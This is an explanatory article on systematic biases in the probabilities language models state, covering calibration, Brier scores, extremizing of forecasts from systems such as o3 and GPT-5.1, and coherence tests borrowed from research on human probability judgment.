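# Biases in the Probabilities That Language Models State

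## How models are asked for probabilities, and how people misjudge them

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, a further round of training that includes learning from human ratings. People then ask the assistant how likely it is that, for example, a bill will pass or its own last answer was right. The probabilities it states contain systematic errors, and psychologists have recorded similar errors in people for some sixty years.

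### One event, three questions

A model's stated probability is the number it writes when someone asks how likely an event is. If a user asks for the chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow as a percentage, the model may write "20%". If the user asks on how many of 100 days like tomorrow it would rain, the model may write "15". If the user asks for a word, it may write "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also asks for words, giving the model a number from 0 to 100 and requesting the word or short phrase that best describes it. All of these replies are text, and the model does not necessarily work out "20%" and "15" from one underlying figure.

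Someone with access to a model's internal values can also give it the words "Tomorrow in Leeds there will be" and read the token probability of "rain", which is the probability the model assigns to that text coming next. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues against treating this number as the model's real opinion and the stated probability as a clumsy report of it. The paper uses the example of a coin that favours heads. A model built to imitate human writing should give "heads" a token probability that matches how often people write it, which reflects habits unrelated to this coin. A model built to answer correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time, so its token probability for "heads" should be 100%. Neither figure is the coin's chance of landing heads, and the paper concludes that one has to ask the model to write that chance down.

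Experiments show that the probability a model states for an outcome can be far from the probability that it picks that outcome. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described to a small open model a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it for a toss. The token probability of "heads" was 67.8%, although the model could usually state such distributions correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. It picked A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it wrote 70 and 30. Eight ways of requesting one draw at a time all failed badly, while both ways of requesting a description came within a few percentage points of the target.

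A model's answer also depends on whether the question asks for a percentage or a count. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models a record of 64 coin tosses and varied the share of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a 10-point rise in that share raised the token probability of heads on the next toss by about 7 points, but raised the answer to "how many heads in the next 100 tosses?" by only 0.2. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, the three smallest models changed their answers by 4 to 7 points. An ideal statistician would get all these figures from one calculation. The gap narrows in larger models. In one with 27 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), the stated count followed the record almost exactly.

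Another weakness of token probabilities is that they depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they measured the answer's token probability. The average token probability rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of prompt determined whether the stated confidence or the token probability was better calibrated.

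Token probabilities can be a better measurement than the number a model states. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the two as separate measurements and assumes they are not equal. Because several phrases can name one event, their token probabilities have to be added together. If "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, the urgent meaning has 0.60, and a rewording that splits it into 0.20 and 0.40 leaves that total unchanged. After adding up phrases and correcting the totals against known cases, Dixon got better results from token probabilities than from the numbers the same models stated. This method requires internal access to the model and a set of known cases, but an ordinary user has only the stated number.

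The probability a model states does carry information, at least in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in three settings that included screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single hidden degree of belief for each case and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full inference. In weak models, it was much less predictive.

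### Four measures

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model gives 70% to 50 events and 35 of them happen, it is calibrated at 70%. If only 25 happen, the model is overconfident, because its answers were too extreme. If 45 happen, it is underconfident, because 90% would have matched the outcomes.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on 3 days in 10. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The *Brier score* distinguishes this forecaster from a more informative one. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Over the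 ten days, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who says 80% before each wet day and 10% before each dry day scores 0.019.

A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if the probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. A model that gives rain 20% and no rain 70% is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that fully accurate probabilities are always coherent, but coherent ones can still be wrong, as when someone gives a fair coin 60% for heads and 40% for tails.

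The fourth item is the *log odds* scale. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The step from 99% to 99.9% is as long on this scale as the step from 50% to 91%, because both take equally strong evidence to justify. An endpoint answer, meaning exactly 0% or 100%, is infinitely far from every other probability, so no finite amount of evidence can justify moving to it. Forecasts that are too close to 50% can be sharpened by multiplying their log odds by a number above 1, which is called extremizing. Doubling the log odds turns 70% into about 84% and leaves 50% unchanged.

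### When a middling answer is a mistake

An answer near the middle can be the best one available, but someone who knows little should not always say 50%. *Inside and outside probability judgment*, by Lagnado and Sloman, describes a novice at the races who knows that eight horses are running and not much else. The sensible probability for any one horse is one in eight, and 50% would be far too high. One in eight is the base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone considers evidence about the particular case, and a person who knows little should stay near it.

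Li and colleagues use the standard formula for an observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias, in which the probability of heads on the next toss, after k heads in n tosses, is (k+1)/(n+2). Two heads in two tosses give 75%, and twenty in twenty give 95%. Both records are all heads, but the more cautious answer is correct for the shorter one. The probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 50%, but one more head raises the first probability to 60% and the second only to 51%.

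Hedging means stating a probability closer to 50% than the available evidence warrants. So an answer of 55% doesn't by itself show that a model is hedging. A critic also needs an independent estimate of what the evidence warrants, which can come from three sources.

It is natural to use outcomes to judge forecasts of world events and a model's confidence in its own answers, since both eventually turn out right or wrong. But judging them this way requires many cases. One event that happens after a 60% forecast shows almost nothing, but if 80% of the events in a large set of 60% forecasts happen, the forecasts were too cautious.

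A model's probability can be checked against a known correct answer when the problem supplies everything needed to compute one, such as tosses of a described coin, draws from an urn, or a medical test with a given error rate and base rate. In these problems, a single reply can be shown to be wrong. However, the correct figure often depends on an assumption the problem doesn't state. The coin formula, for example, assumes no prior view of the coin's bias.

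When events are logically related, the rules of probability can be used to check a model's answers without knowing the outcomes or a correct answer. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability that B happens without A must equal the probability that at least one of them happens. A model that answers 50% to every question gets 100% on one side and 50% on the other. Such checks can therefore reveal shrinkage, a pull of all judgements toward a fixed value, usually 50%, but they can't identify which answers are wrong.

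None of the three applies to some questions, such as what probability "unlikely" should mean. No outcome or theorem determines that number, so a model's interpretation of the word can only be compared with how people use it.

### The human record

People give probabilities too close to 50% in some tasks and too close to 0% or 100% in others. The best-known example of the first error is conservatism, which the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968. Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue chips, the other with the colours reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. When asked how likely it was that the bag was the mostly red one, people typically answered between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is 97%. The draws should raise the natural log odds by 3.4,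 but an answer of 75% raises them by only 1.1, about a third as much.

People err in the other direction when asked about their own knowledge. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Participants were wrong too often when they said they were certain, and they were willing to stake money on their confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that overconfidence is worst on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on easy ones.

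To reconcile these results, Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people focus on how striking the evidence looks and give too little weight to how much of it there is. This makes people overconfident when a few coin tosses give a lopsided result, and underconfident when a large sample leans slightly one way. Random error in people's answers may explain part of both patterns.

Some people who write 50% do not mean it as a probability. Surveys that asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, found an unexpected bump of answers at 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced it to the open-ended scale. The bump vanished when they listed explicit response options, and they concluded that some respondents had been using "fifty–fifty" to say that they had no idea. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*,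 likewise describe people who write 50 as shorthand for the phrase, without intending the number. A few such 50s among answers near 5% raise the mean considerably, and a reader who sees only the mean may conclude that everyone overestimates the risk. Format also affects people who receive probabilities. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found a smaller fifty-fifty bump when the probabilities were given as numbers than when they were given only in words.

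People also round. Manski and Molinari (2010) found that answers on a scale of 0 to 100 in a large American survey of older adults cluster on multiples of 5 and 10. Language models do the same. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that their models mostly stated confidence in multiples of 5, and compared this to the way people talk. Rounding on its own reduces accuracy only slightly in the middle of the scale, but near the ends it can turn 98% into 100%, which is an infinite jump in log odds.

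People also neglect base rates, which means they focus on the description of a particular case and give too little weight to the background frequency. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave people short personality sketches and asked for the probability that the person described was an engineer. Some participants read that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. One sketch contained nothing useful about the man's profession, so the right answer was the share of engineers, 70% or 30%, but participants said 50%.

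In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

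People also give an event a higher total probability when a question splits it into parts. In Tversky and Koehler (1994), participants put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. In one family of theories, several errors of this sort arise because people judge from a few remembered or imagined examples.

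A well-known finding about gambling resembles these errors but is different. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered people a choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000. The two are worth the same on average, and 72% of people took the gamble. They had not misjudged the probability, because the question stated it. They gave a small probability more weight in the decision than its size called for. Kahneman and Tversky state explicitly that such decision weights do not measure belief, so a person can believe the chance is one in a thousand, say so when asked, and still take the gamble.

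The same caution applies to inferring a model's probabilities from its bets. Smolin and Wilder posed decisions in several forms that call for the same choice from anyone who maximises average gain. For instance, one form was "act if the probability is above one third", and another was a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was posed as a bet. The strongest model showed almost no such difference. Reluctance to bet may reflect risk aversion, so a refused bet is poor evidence that a model's stated probability was too high.

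## Forecasts of world events that stay too close to 50%

The most direct claim that language models hedge is about forecasts of world events. Researchers at the AI laboratory of Bridgewater, an American investment firm, built a forecasting system around o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *AIA Forecaster* and conclude that models "hedge too much and are too cautious". They say that an event with a true probability of 85% often gets a forecast of 60%, and a certain event often gets 95%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes the hedging. Changing the prompt did little to help, so they corrected the numbers afterwards.

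For each question, ten copies of o3 search the news independently, and each writes a probability. Another copy looks for points where the ten disagree and runs further searches to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten probabilities only if it has high confidence in the change. A fixed formula then moves the result away from 50%.

Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so the claim that models' forecasts stay too close to 50% needs indirect evidence. Alur and colleagues offer two excerpts from o3's reasoning and a statistical test.

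### A bond index and a swimming record

Both excerpts come from forecasts made on 21 July 2024 about 20 August. One question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over the month, which it did. o3 wrote that such indices rise in roughly 61% of months. It started from 62%, weighed the interest the bonds were paying against the risk of bad news from the Federal Reserve, and settled on 60%.

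This is weak evidence of hedging, because 60% is only one point below the base rate that o3 cited. If bonds rise in 61 months out of 100, a forecaster who knows nothing else should say 61% every time, and that forecast will look too low in the 61 months when they rise. The rise alone doesn't show that 60% was too low, and the excerpt contains no fact that justified a much higher number. It mentions a small advantage from interest payments, but o3 judged that other risks cancelled it out.

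The other question asked whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle, according to Wikipedia. o3 answered 97%, and Cielo kept the record. This is a better example because o3 wrote that it was lowering its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unlikely events. It had also worked out that a record this old has about a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week. Over 30 days that comes to about 0.6%, so the record's history alone supports a forecast of 99.4%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a similar base rate of 99% for a larger set of questions about whether swimming world records will stand.

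But o3 also gave a reason to go lower. Swimmers break records mostly at major meets, and the Paris Olympics fell within the month. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether the Olympics justified taking off two more points. If 99.4% was right, forecasting 97% worsened the expected Brier score by only 0.0006.

Both events happened, and choosing two that didn't could make o3 look overconfident instead. The claim that o3 hedges therefore depends on the statistical test.

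### Multiplying the log odds by the square root of three

In the system's final step, extremizing, Alur and colleagues multiply the log odds of every forecast by the square root of 3, about 1.73. A forecast of 60%, for example, has odds of 0.60 divided by 0.40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 0.702. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 2.02, and 2.02 divided by 3.02 is a probability of about 67%.

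| Original forecast | Log odds | Log odds × √3 | New forecast | The change helps on average if the right probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no change |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 6.02 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Forecasts below 50% move down by the same amounts, so 40% becomes 33%. The last column follows from the Brier score, which is better on average for whichever forecast is closer to the right probability. Extremizing therefore helps when the right probability is past the midpoint between the old forecast and the new one. For the bond index, it would have hurt if the 61% base rate was right, because 60% is much closer to 61% than 67% is. For the swimming record, it would have helped slightly if the right probability was 99.4%.

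The formula is a special case of Platt scaling, a standard correction that multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. Statisticians usually fit both numbers to past outcomes. Alur and colleagues set the added number to zero and took the factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), who had proposed it for combining the forecasts of several experts. Using an existing factor kept them from tuning it to their own test questions, but it also means that √3 isn't an estimate of how much language models hedge.

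They ran the test on ForecastBench, a public collection of yes-or-no questions. Some come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others are about changes in published figures such as share prices or interest rates. On 498 questions from July 2024, the average of o3's ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremizing lowered it to 0.1076, a 5.6% improvement. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Extremizing hardly changes forecasts nearer 50%, and forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to improve. When the researchers instead fitted the correction to an older set of questions and applied it to these, the score was 0.1104, so the size of the gain depends partly on how they chose the factor.

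The system's uncorrected forecasts on these questions were underconfident, but so were human forecasts. ForecastBench also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Alur and colleagues took the median forecast of about eight superforecasters on each question and tried a range of extremizing factors. The best was 1.72, almost exactly √3. A gain from extremizing therefore doesn't prove that a bias comes from training a chatbot, because the superforecasters' median forecasts gain from it too.

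The best factor for the Bridgewater system was higher, at 2.27, which may mean that o3 was more cautious than the superforecasters. But neither factor has a margin of error, and raising the system's factor from 1.73 to 2.27 brought only a modest further gain.

### Why a combined forecast lands nearer the middle

The o3 forecasts and the superforecasters' forecasts each combine several individual forecasts. Baron, Mellers and colleagues explained in 2014 why combined forecasts tend to need extremizing, or moving further from 50%, even when the individual forecasters are sound.

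Forecasts stay too close to 50% partly because the probability scale has ends. A forecaster who should say 95% can err upwards by at most 5 points but downwards by as much as 95, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Murphy gives an example from software that runs a model five times on each question. If four runs say 95% and the fifth crashes and counts as 50%, the average is 86%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 91%. The median stays at 95% because it doesn't depend on how far the stray answer is from the others.

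The rest of the explanation is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two people start at 50% on some question, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70% on its own. Both justifiably say 70%, so the average and median of their forecasts are also 70%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence, and knew they were independent, would square the odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. About 84% of the events that such pairs put at 70% will happen, so the combined forecast is too cautious even though neither person hedged.

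The ends of the probability scale seem to have mattered little for o3. They affect the average but not the median, and Alur and colleagues found that the two did equally well before any correction, with scores of 0.1140 and 0.1138. Divided information is a more likely explanation, because the ten copies searched separately and often found different articles. But copies of one model share most of their information, which limits how much ten can add to one. Some of the gain from correction may therefore come from individual forecasts that were too close to 50%.

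An average near 50% can also be a sensible response to disagreement. Murphy describes a question from 2025 about whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July. Four of five runs did not account for the site's use of static map images, which editors rarely update. The fifth did, and gave 28%. The five forecasts averaged 57%, and the answer was no. Extremizing would have moved the average to 62%, further from the correct answer.

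### The same correction makes GPT-5.1 worse

In 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues, from the same Bridgewater laboratory and MIT, found that the formula failed on a newer model. Their paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, was mainly about repairing contradictions between a model's forecasts for related events. For each ForecastBench question, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write several related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then searched web pages from before the forecast date and gave a probability and its reasons for every question in the group. Finally, a smaller model read the whole group and revised the forecasts. The researchers had trained it on earlier ForecastBench questions, rewarding accuracy, consistency and closeness to GPT-5.1's original numbers.

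The test covered 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The smaller model's revisions improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Yuan and colleagues also applied the √3 formula to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, which worsened the score to 0.1542. This 1.7% loss is small, and they report no significance test for it. By contrast, o3's forecasts had improved by 5.6%.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
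|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| ForecastBench questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| What the formula corrected | average of ten runs | single runs |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The prompts differed too. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that its score would reward precision and penalize overconfidence. The warning against overconfidence should push the model's forecasts towards 50%, which would leave more for extremizing to gain. Because extremizing failed anyway, the result is harder to reconcile with a general tendency to hedge.

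The difference between single runs and averages is a more promising explanation. Yuan and colleagues call the corrected numbers ensemble means in one passage, but their starting score of 0.1517 comes from single runs. Averaging the forecasts from ten GPT-5.1 runs gave a score of 0.1417.

Single runs contain random scatter, which makes forecasts too extreme. Murphy found, for example, that every forecasting method in a comparison did no better than chance on share prices. Suppose the right answer to every share-price question is 50%, and a model says 40% on half of its runs and 60% on the other half. The events it puts at 60% happen only half the time, so its single answers are overconfident. Extremizing makes them worse by turning 60% into 67%. The average of many runs is 50%, and extremizing leaves that unchanged. So extremizing could make a model's single-run forecasts worse and its averaged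 forecasts better, even if the model is equally cautious in both cases.

Averaging a model's runs improves its Brier score more when the runs vary more, so the published scores allow a rough estimate of the scatter. Averaging improved GPT-5.1's score by 0.0100, which implies that its runs typically landed about 10 percentage points from their mean. It improved o3's score by 0.0042, which implies about 7 points. GPT-5.1's single runs therefore had more noise for the formula to amplify.

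Another comparison in the same paper is evidence that GPT-5.1 does not hedge strongly. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of the smaller model that saw the questions and the probabilities but not GPT-5.1's reasons. This version could have learned to move every forecast away from 50% if that had helped, but it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, compared with 9.3% for the version that read the reasons. Most of the available improvement therefore came from reconsidering the evidence rather than rescaling the probabilities.

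Mild hedging is still possible. Suppose the ideal factor for GPT-5.1 were 1.3. A forecast of 60% should then become 63%, but the √3 formula would raise it to 67%, which is further from 63% than the original forecast was. Yuan and colleagues tried no other factor. Neither paper reports what the formula does to single runs of o3 or to the ten-run average of GPT-5.1. Those two results would show how much of the disagreement comes from averaging.

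Extremizing also depends on the information behind the forecast, since it pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets with and without web search. On the 64 markets that soon closed, it scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who stays between 40% and 60% would score no worse than 0.36 even if they were wrong on every question, so without search the system must have made many confident mistakes.

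### Calibration in forecasting tournaments

The suspicion that chatbots drift towards 50% predates the Bridgewater system. In the summer of 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023). They scored it on 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The median of the human forecasters scored 0.07.

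Schoenegger and Park wondered whether human-feedback training had moved GPT-4's forecasts toward 50%, so they compared how far its forecasts and the crowd's spread around 50%. GPT-4's forecasts were less spread out, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). With 23 questions, the test could have missed a real difference. Even a significant difference would not have shown hedging, because a forecaster who knows less should stay closer to 50%.

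The spread that Schoenegger and Park report implies that GPT-4's forecasts typically lay a little over 20 points from 50%, near 30% or 70%. They were on the right side of 50% for 16 of the 23 questions, or 70%, so GPT-4's confidence was about what its record justified. The human crowd's forecasts typically lay about 30 points from 50%, near 20% or 80%, but were on the right side for 22 of the 23 questions. In this small sample, the crowd was more cautious than its record justified, as one would expect of a combined forecast.

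In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a larger study of older models, Spiro (2026) found a different error after giving 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without web search. When a model's forecast was around 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. Averaged over all questions, the forecasts were too high by 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Spiro calls the pattern in the middle of the scale overconfidence, but "a bias towards 'yes'" describes it better. If every forecast is 12 points too high, a forecast of 40% should be 28% and a forecast of 60% should be 48%. Extremizing, which moves forecasts away from 50%, would move the first in the right direction and the second in the wrong one, and would leave a 50% forecast unchanged.

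Most of the events that forecasting sites ask about don't happen, so a model that states 50% when it lacks information will give probabilities that are far too high on average. In a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems, which Murphy also used, 22% of the 113 questions resolved "yes".

The models Spiro tested may have been trained on some of the outcomes, since many of the questions had resolved years earlier. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and correct. Removing them raised GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.24, where lower is better. But this filter also removes easy questions that the models got right without a leak, so 0.24 probably overstates GPT-4o's error.

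Models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up with the human experts. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Equal Brier scores would not imply equal calibration, however. A system that searches more widely but gives probabilities too close to 50% can score the same as a person who knows less but gives well-calibrated ones.

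The same problem affects the results of FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI forecasters with professionals. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and Metaculus reports that the professionals were still ahead. The ranking doesn't show whether the bots lost points by hedging, by being overconfident or by missing news. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview, most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and cap it at a minimum and a maximum. The adjustment could move a forecast in either direction, but caps can only make it less extreme, so their use suggests that the builders don't think their bots are always too cautious.

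Murphy's study gives the most direct evidence on a 2026 system. Murphy tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search on 400 ForecastBench questions from the autumn of 2025, and fitted Platt scaling to the outcomes rather than fixing the factor at √3. The factor could therefore come out above 1 if the forecasts were too close to 50%, or below 1 if they were too far from it. The correction didn't clearly improve the forecasts overall, even though the fitting data could include forecasts about the same underlying question for other dates, which somewhat favored the correction. In earlier trials with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, calibration had brought small gains, which were larger when the model wasn't given the market price.

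Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. Only the overconfidence came from the language model, Gemini. Gemini had handled seasonal data such as temperatures badly, so for DBnomics questions Murphy's software instead submitted the output of a simple statistical program that looks for similar stretches in past data.

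## Logically related events whose probabilities do not add up

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 33%, of cold without rain at 25%, and of rain or cold at 50%. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 58%. Researchers have used gaps like this to look for shrinkage, first in people and then in language models.

### Sums that should equal zero

Rearranged to equal zero, the rule for any two events A and B is

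P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Psychologists call such an equation a probabilistic identity.

Suppose all of someone's answers shrink toward 50% in the same way, so that each answer is a fixed fraction of the right probability plus a fixed amount. In the identity, the fractions sum to zero because the right probabilities do. The fixed amounts cancel only if the identity adds as many terms as it subtracts. It adds two and subtracts one, so the answers sum to one fixed amount instead of zero.

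Other identities leave different remainders. P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) adds two terms and subtracts two, so it comes to zero however strong the shrinkage is. P(A without B) + P(B without A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) adds three and subtracts one, which leaves two fixed amounts. Answering 50% to every question would give remainders of 0, 0.5 and 1 on identities that leave zero, one and two fixed amounts. Answers that were too extreme would make the last two remainders negative, and random errors that average out would leave all three at zero.

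### Two models of human judgement

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people judge probabilities by counting remembered episodes and sometimes miscount. In their model, memory holds m episodes, and each has a flag that records whether event A occurred. A share p of the flags say yes. The person reads all of them but misreads each one with a small probability d. On average they correctly count a share 1−d of the mp yes flags and wrongly count a share d of the m(1−p) no flags. Dividing the total by m gives

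mean judgement = p(1−d) + (1−p)d = (1−2d)p + d.

If d, the chance of misreading a flag, is 10%, an event with a probability of 90% gets an average answer of 82%, and one with a probability of 10% gets 18%. The averages shift toward the middle of the scale without any preference for it, because common events have more yes flags than no flags to misread, and rare events have more no flags.

Costello and Watts argue that people follow the rules of probability apart from this noise. Their evidence is the balanced identity, which has two added and two subtracted terms. In their experiments, people's separate answers were biased, but the balanced sums averaged close to zero. If people instead used unrelated rules of thumb for "and" and "or" questions, there would be no reason for the biases to cancel.

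The Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020, attributes shrinkage to caution. The person recalls or imagines N cases and counts the number x in which the event happens. Because a handful of cases is unreliable, they also add b imaginary cases in which it happens and b in which it does not. Their answer is (x+b)/(N+2b). With b equal to 1, this is the formula for coin tosses given earlier, (k+1)/(n+2). Since x averages Np,

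mean judgement = (Np+b)/(N+2b).

This is also a fraction of p plus a fixed amount. The two models predict the same average when d = b/(N+2b), because 1−2d is then N/(N+2b). We therefore can't tell from average answers whether a person misreads memories or makes a sensible allowance for having few of them.

If N = 10 and b = 1, and the correct probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for rain or cold, then the average judgements are 4/12, 3/12 and 6/12. Adding the first two probabilities and subtracting the third gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the correct values. For the average judgements, it gives 4/12 + 3/12 − 6/12 = 1/12, or about 0.083, which equals b/(N + 2b).

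The extremizing factor from the forecasting studies, the square root of 3, corresponds to a stronger pull toward 0.5. If a forecaster divided the log odds of the same three probabilities by this factor, the answers would be 0.38, 0.31 and 0.50, and the first two would sum to 0.19 more than the third.

The same averages can come from people who write "50" when they have no idea. Someone who did this on one question in six, and gave the right probability on the other five, would average (5/6)p + 1/12, which is the same line that N = 10 and b = 1 produce.

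These explanations differ in how single answers scatter. With N = 10 and b = 1, the Bayesian Sampler never gives an answer below 1/12 or above 11/12. Its answers typically vary by 13 points when the right value is 50%, by 8 points when it is 10%, and not at all when the event is impossible. In the original noise model, the scatter is the same for every event, because the person reads every flag and each has the same chance of error. A version in which people read only a random sample of flags would also produce more scatter near the middle of the scale.

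### The same remainders in language models

Zhu and Griffiths were the first to apply this set of identities to language models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events. Twelve concerned the weather on a randomly chosen day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve concerned politics and society by 2025, such as whether Britain and Greece had left the European Union. For each pair, A and B, they asked separately for the probability of A, B, both, either, and each without the other, and told the model to reply only with a number between 0 and 1.

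The remainders matched the human pattern in all four models. They were near zero for balanced identities, above zero for identities with one extra added term, and higher still for those with two. The larger model in each family had smaller remainders, but no model was fully coherent.

The researchers also asked each model each question five times, using a setting that lets answers vary. Like people's answers, the models' answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. This pattern is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the remainders are, because answers that average 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 have little room to vary. Almost any source of random error would produce a similar pattern.

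Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results fit both models of human judgment. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can, under certain assumptions, amount to combining the prompt with a prior view of a hidden probability. Their experiment did not test two of these assumptions: that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not strictly hold for tokens, and that the probability the model states is the hidden one.

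They also point out that a model answering 0.5 to everything would leave similar remainders. The repeated answers varied, so none of the models did this throughout. But if a model fell back on 0.5 for some questions and answered the others well, its average answers would be hard to distinguish from those of a model that moved every answer slightly toward 0.5.

### When "A and B" gets more than B

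Shrinkage toward 50% cannot fully explain the conjunction fallacy, because it doesn't change which of two probabilities is larger. Random error can reverse two close answers, but if both answers scatter equally, it should do so no more than about half the time. In the Linda problem, about 85% of people made the error of judging a feminist bank teller more likely than a bank teller, which is more often than random error of this kind would predict.

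*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) explains that supporters of the two human models therefore also assume that compound events get more noise in one model and fewer samples in the other. Suppose B has a probability of 10% and "A and B" has 8%. With b = 1, someone who recalls ten cases for B but only five for "A and B" will on average judge B at 16.7% and "A and B" at 20%.

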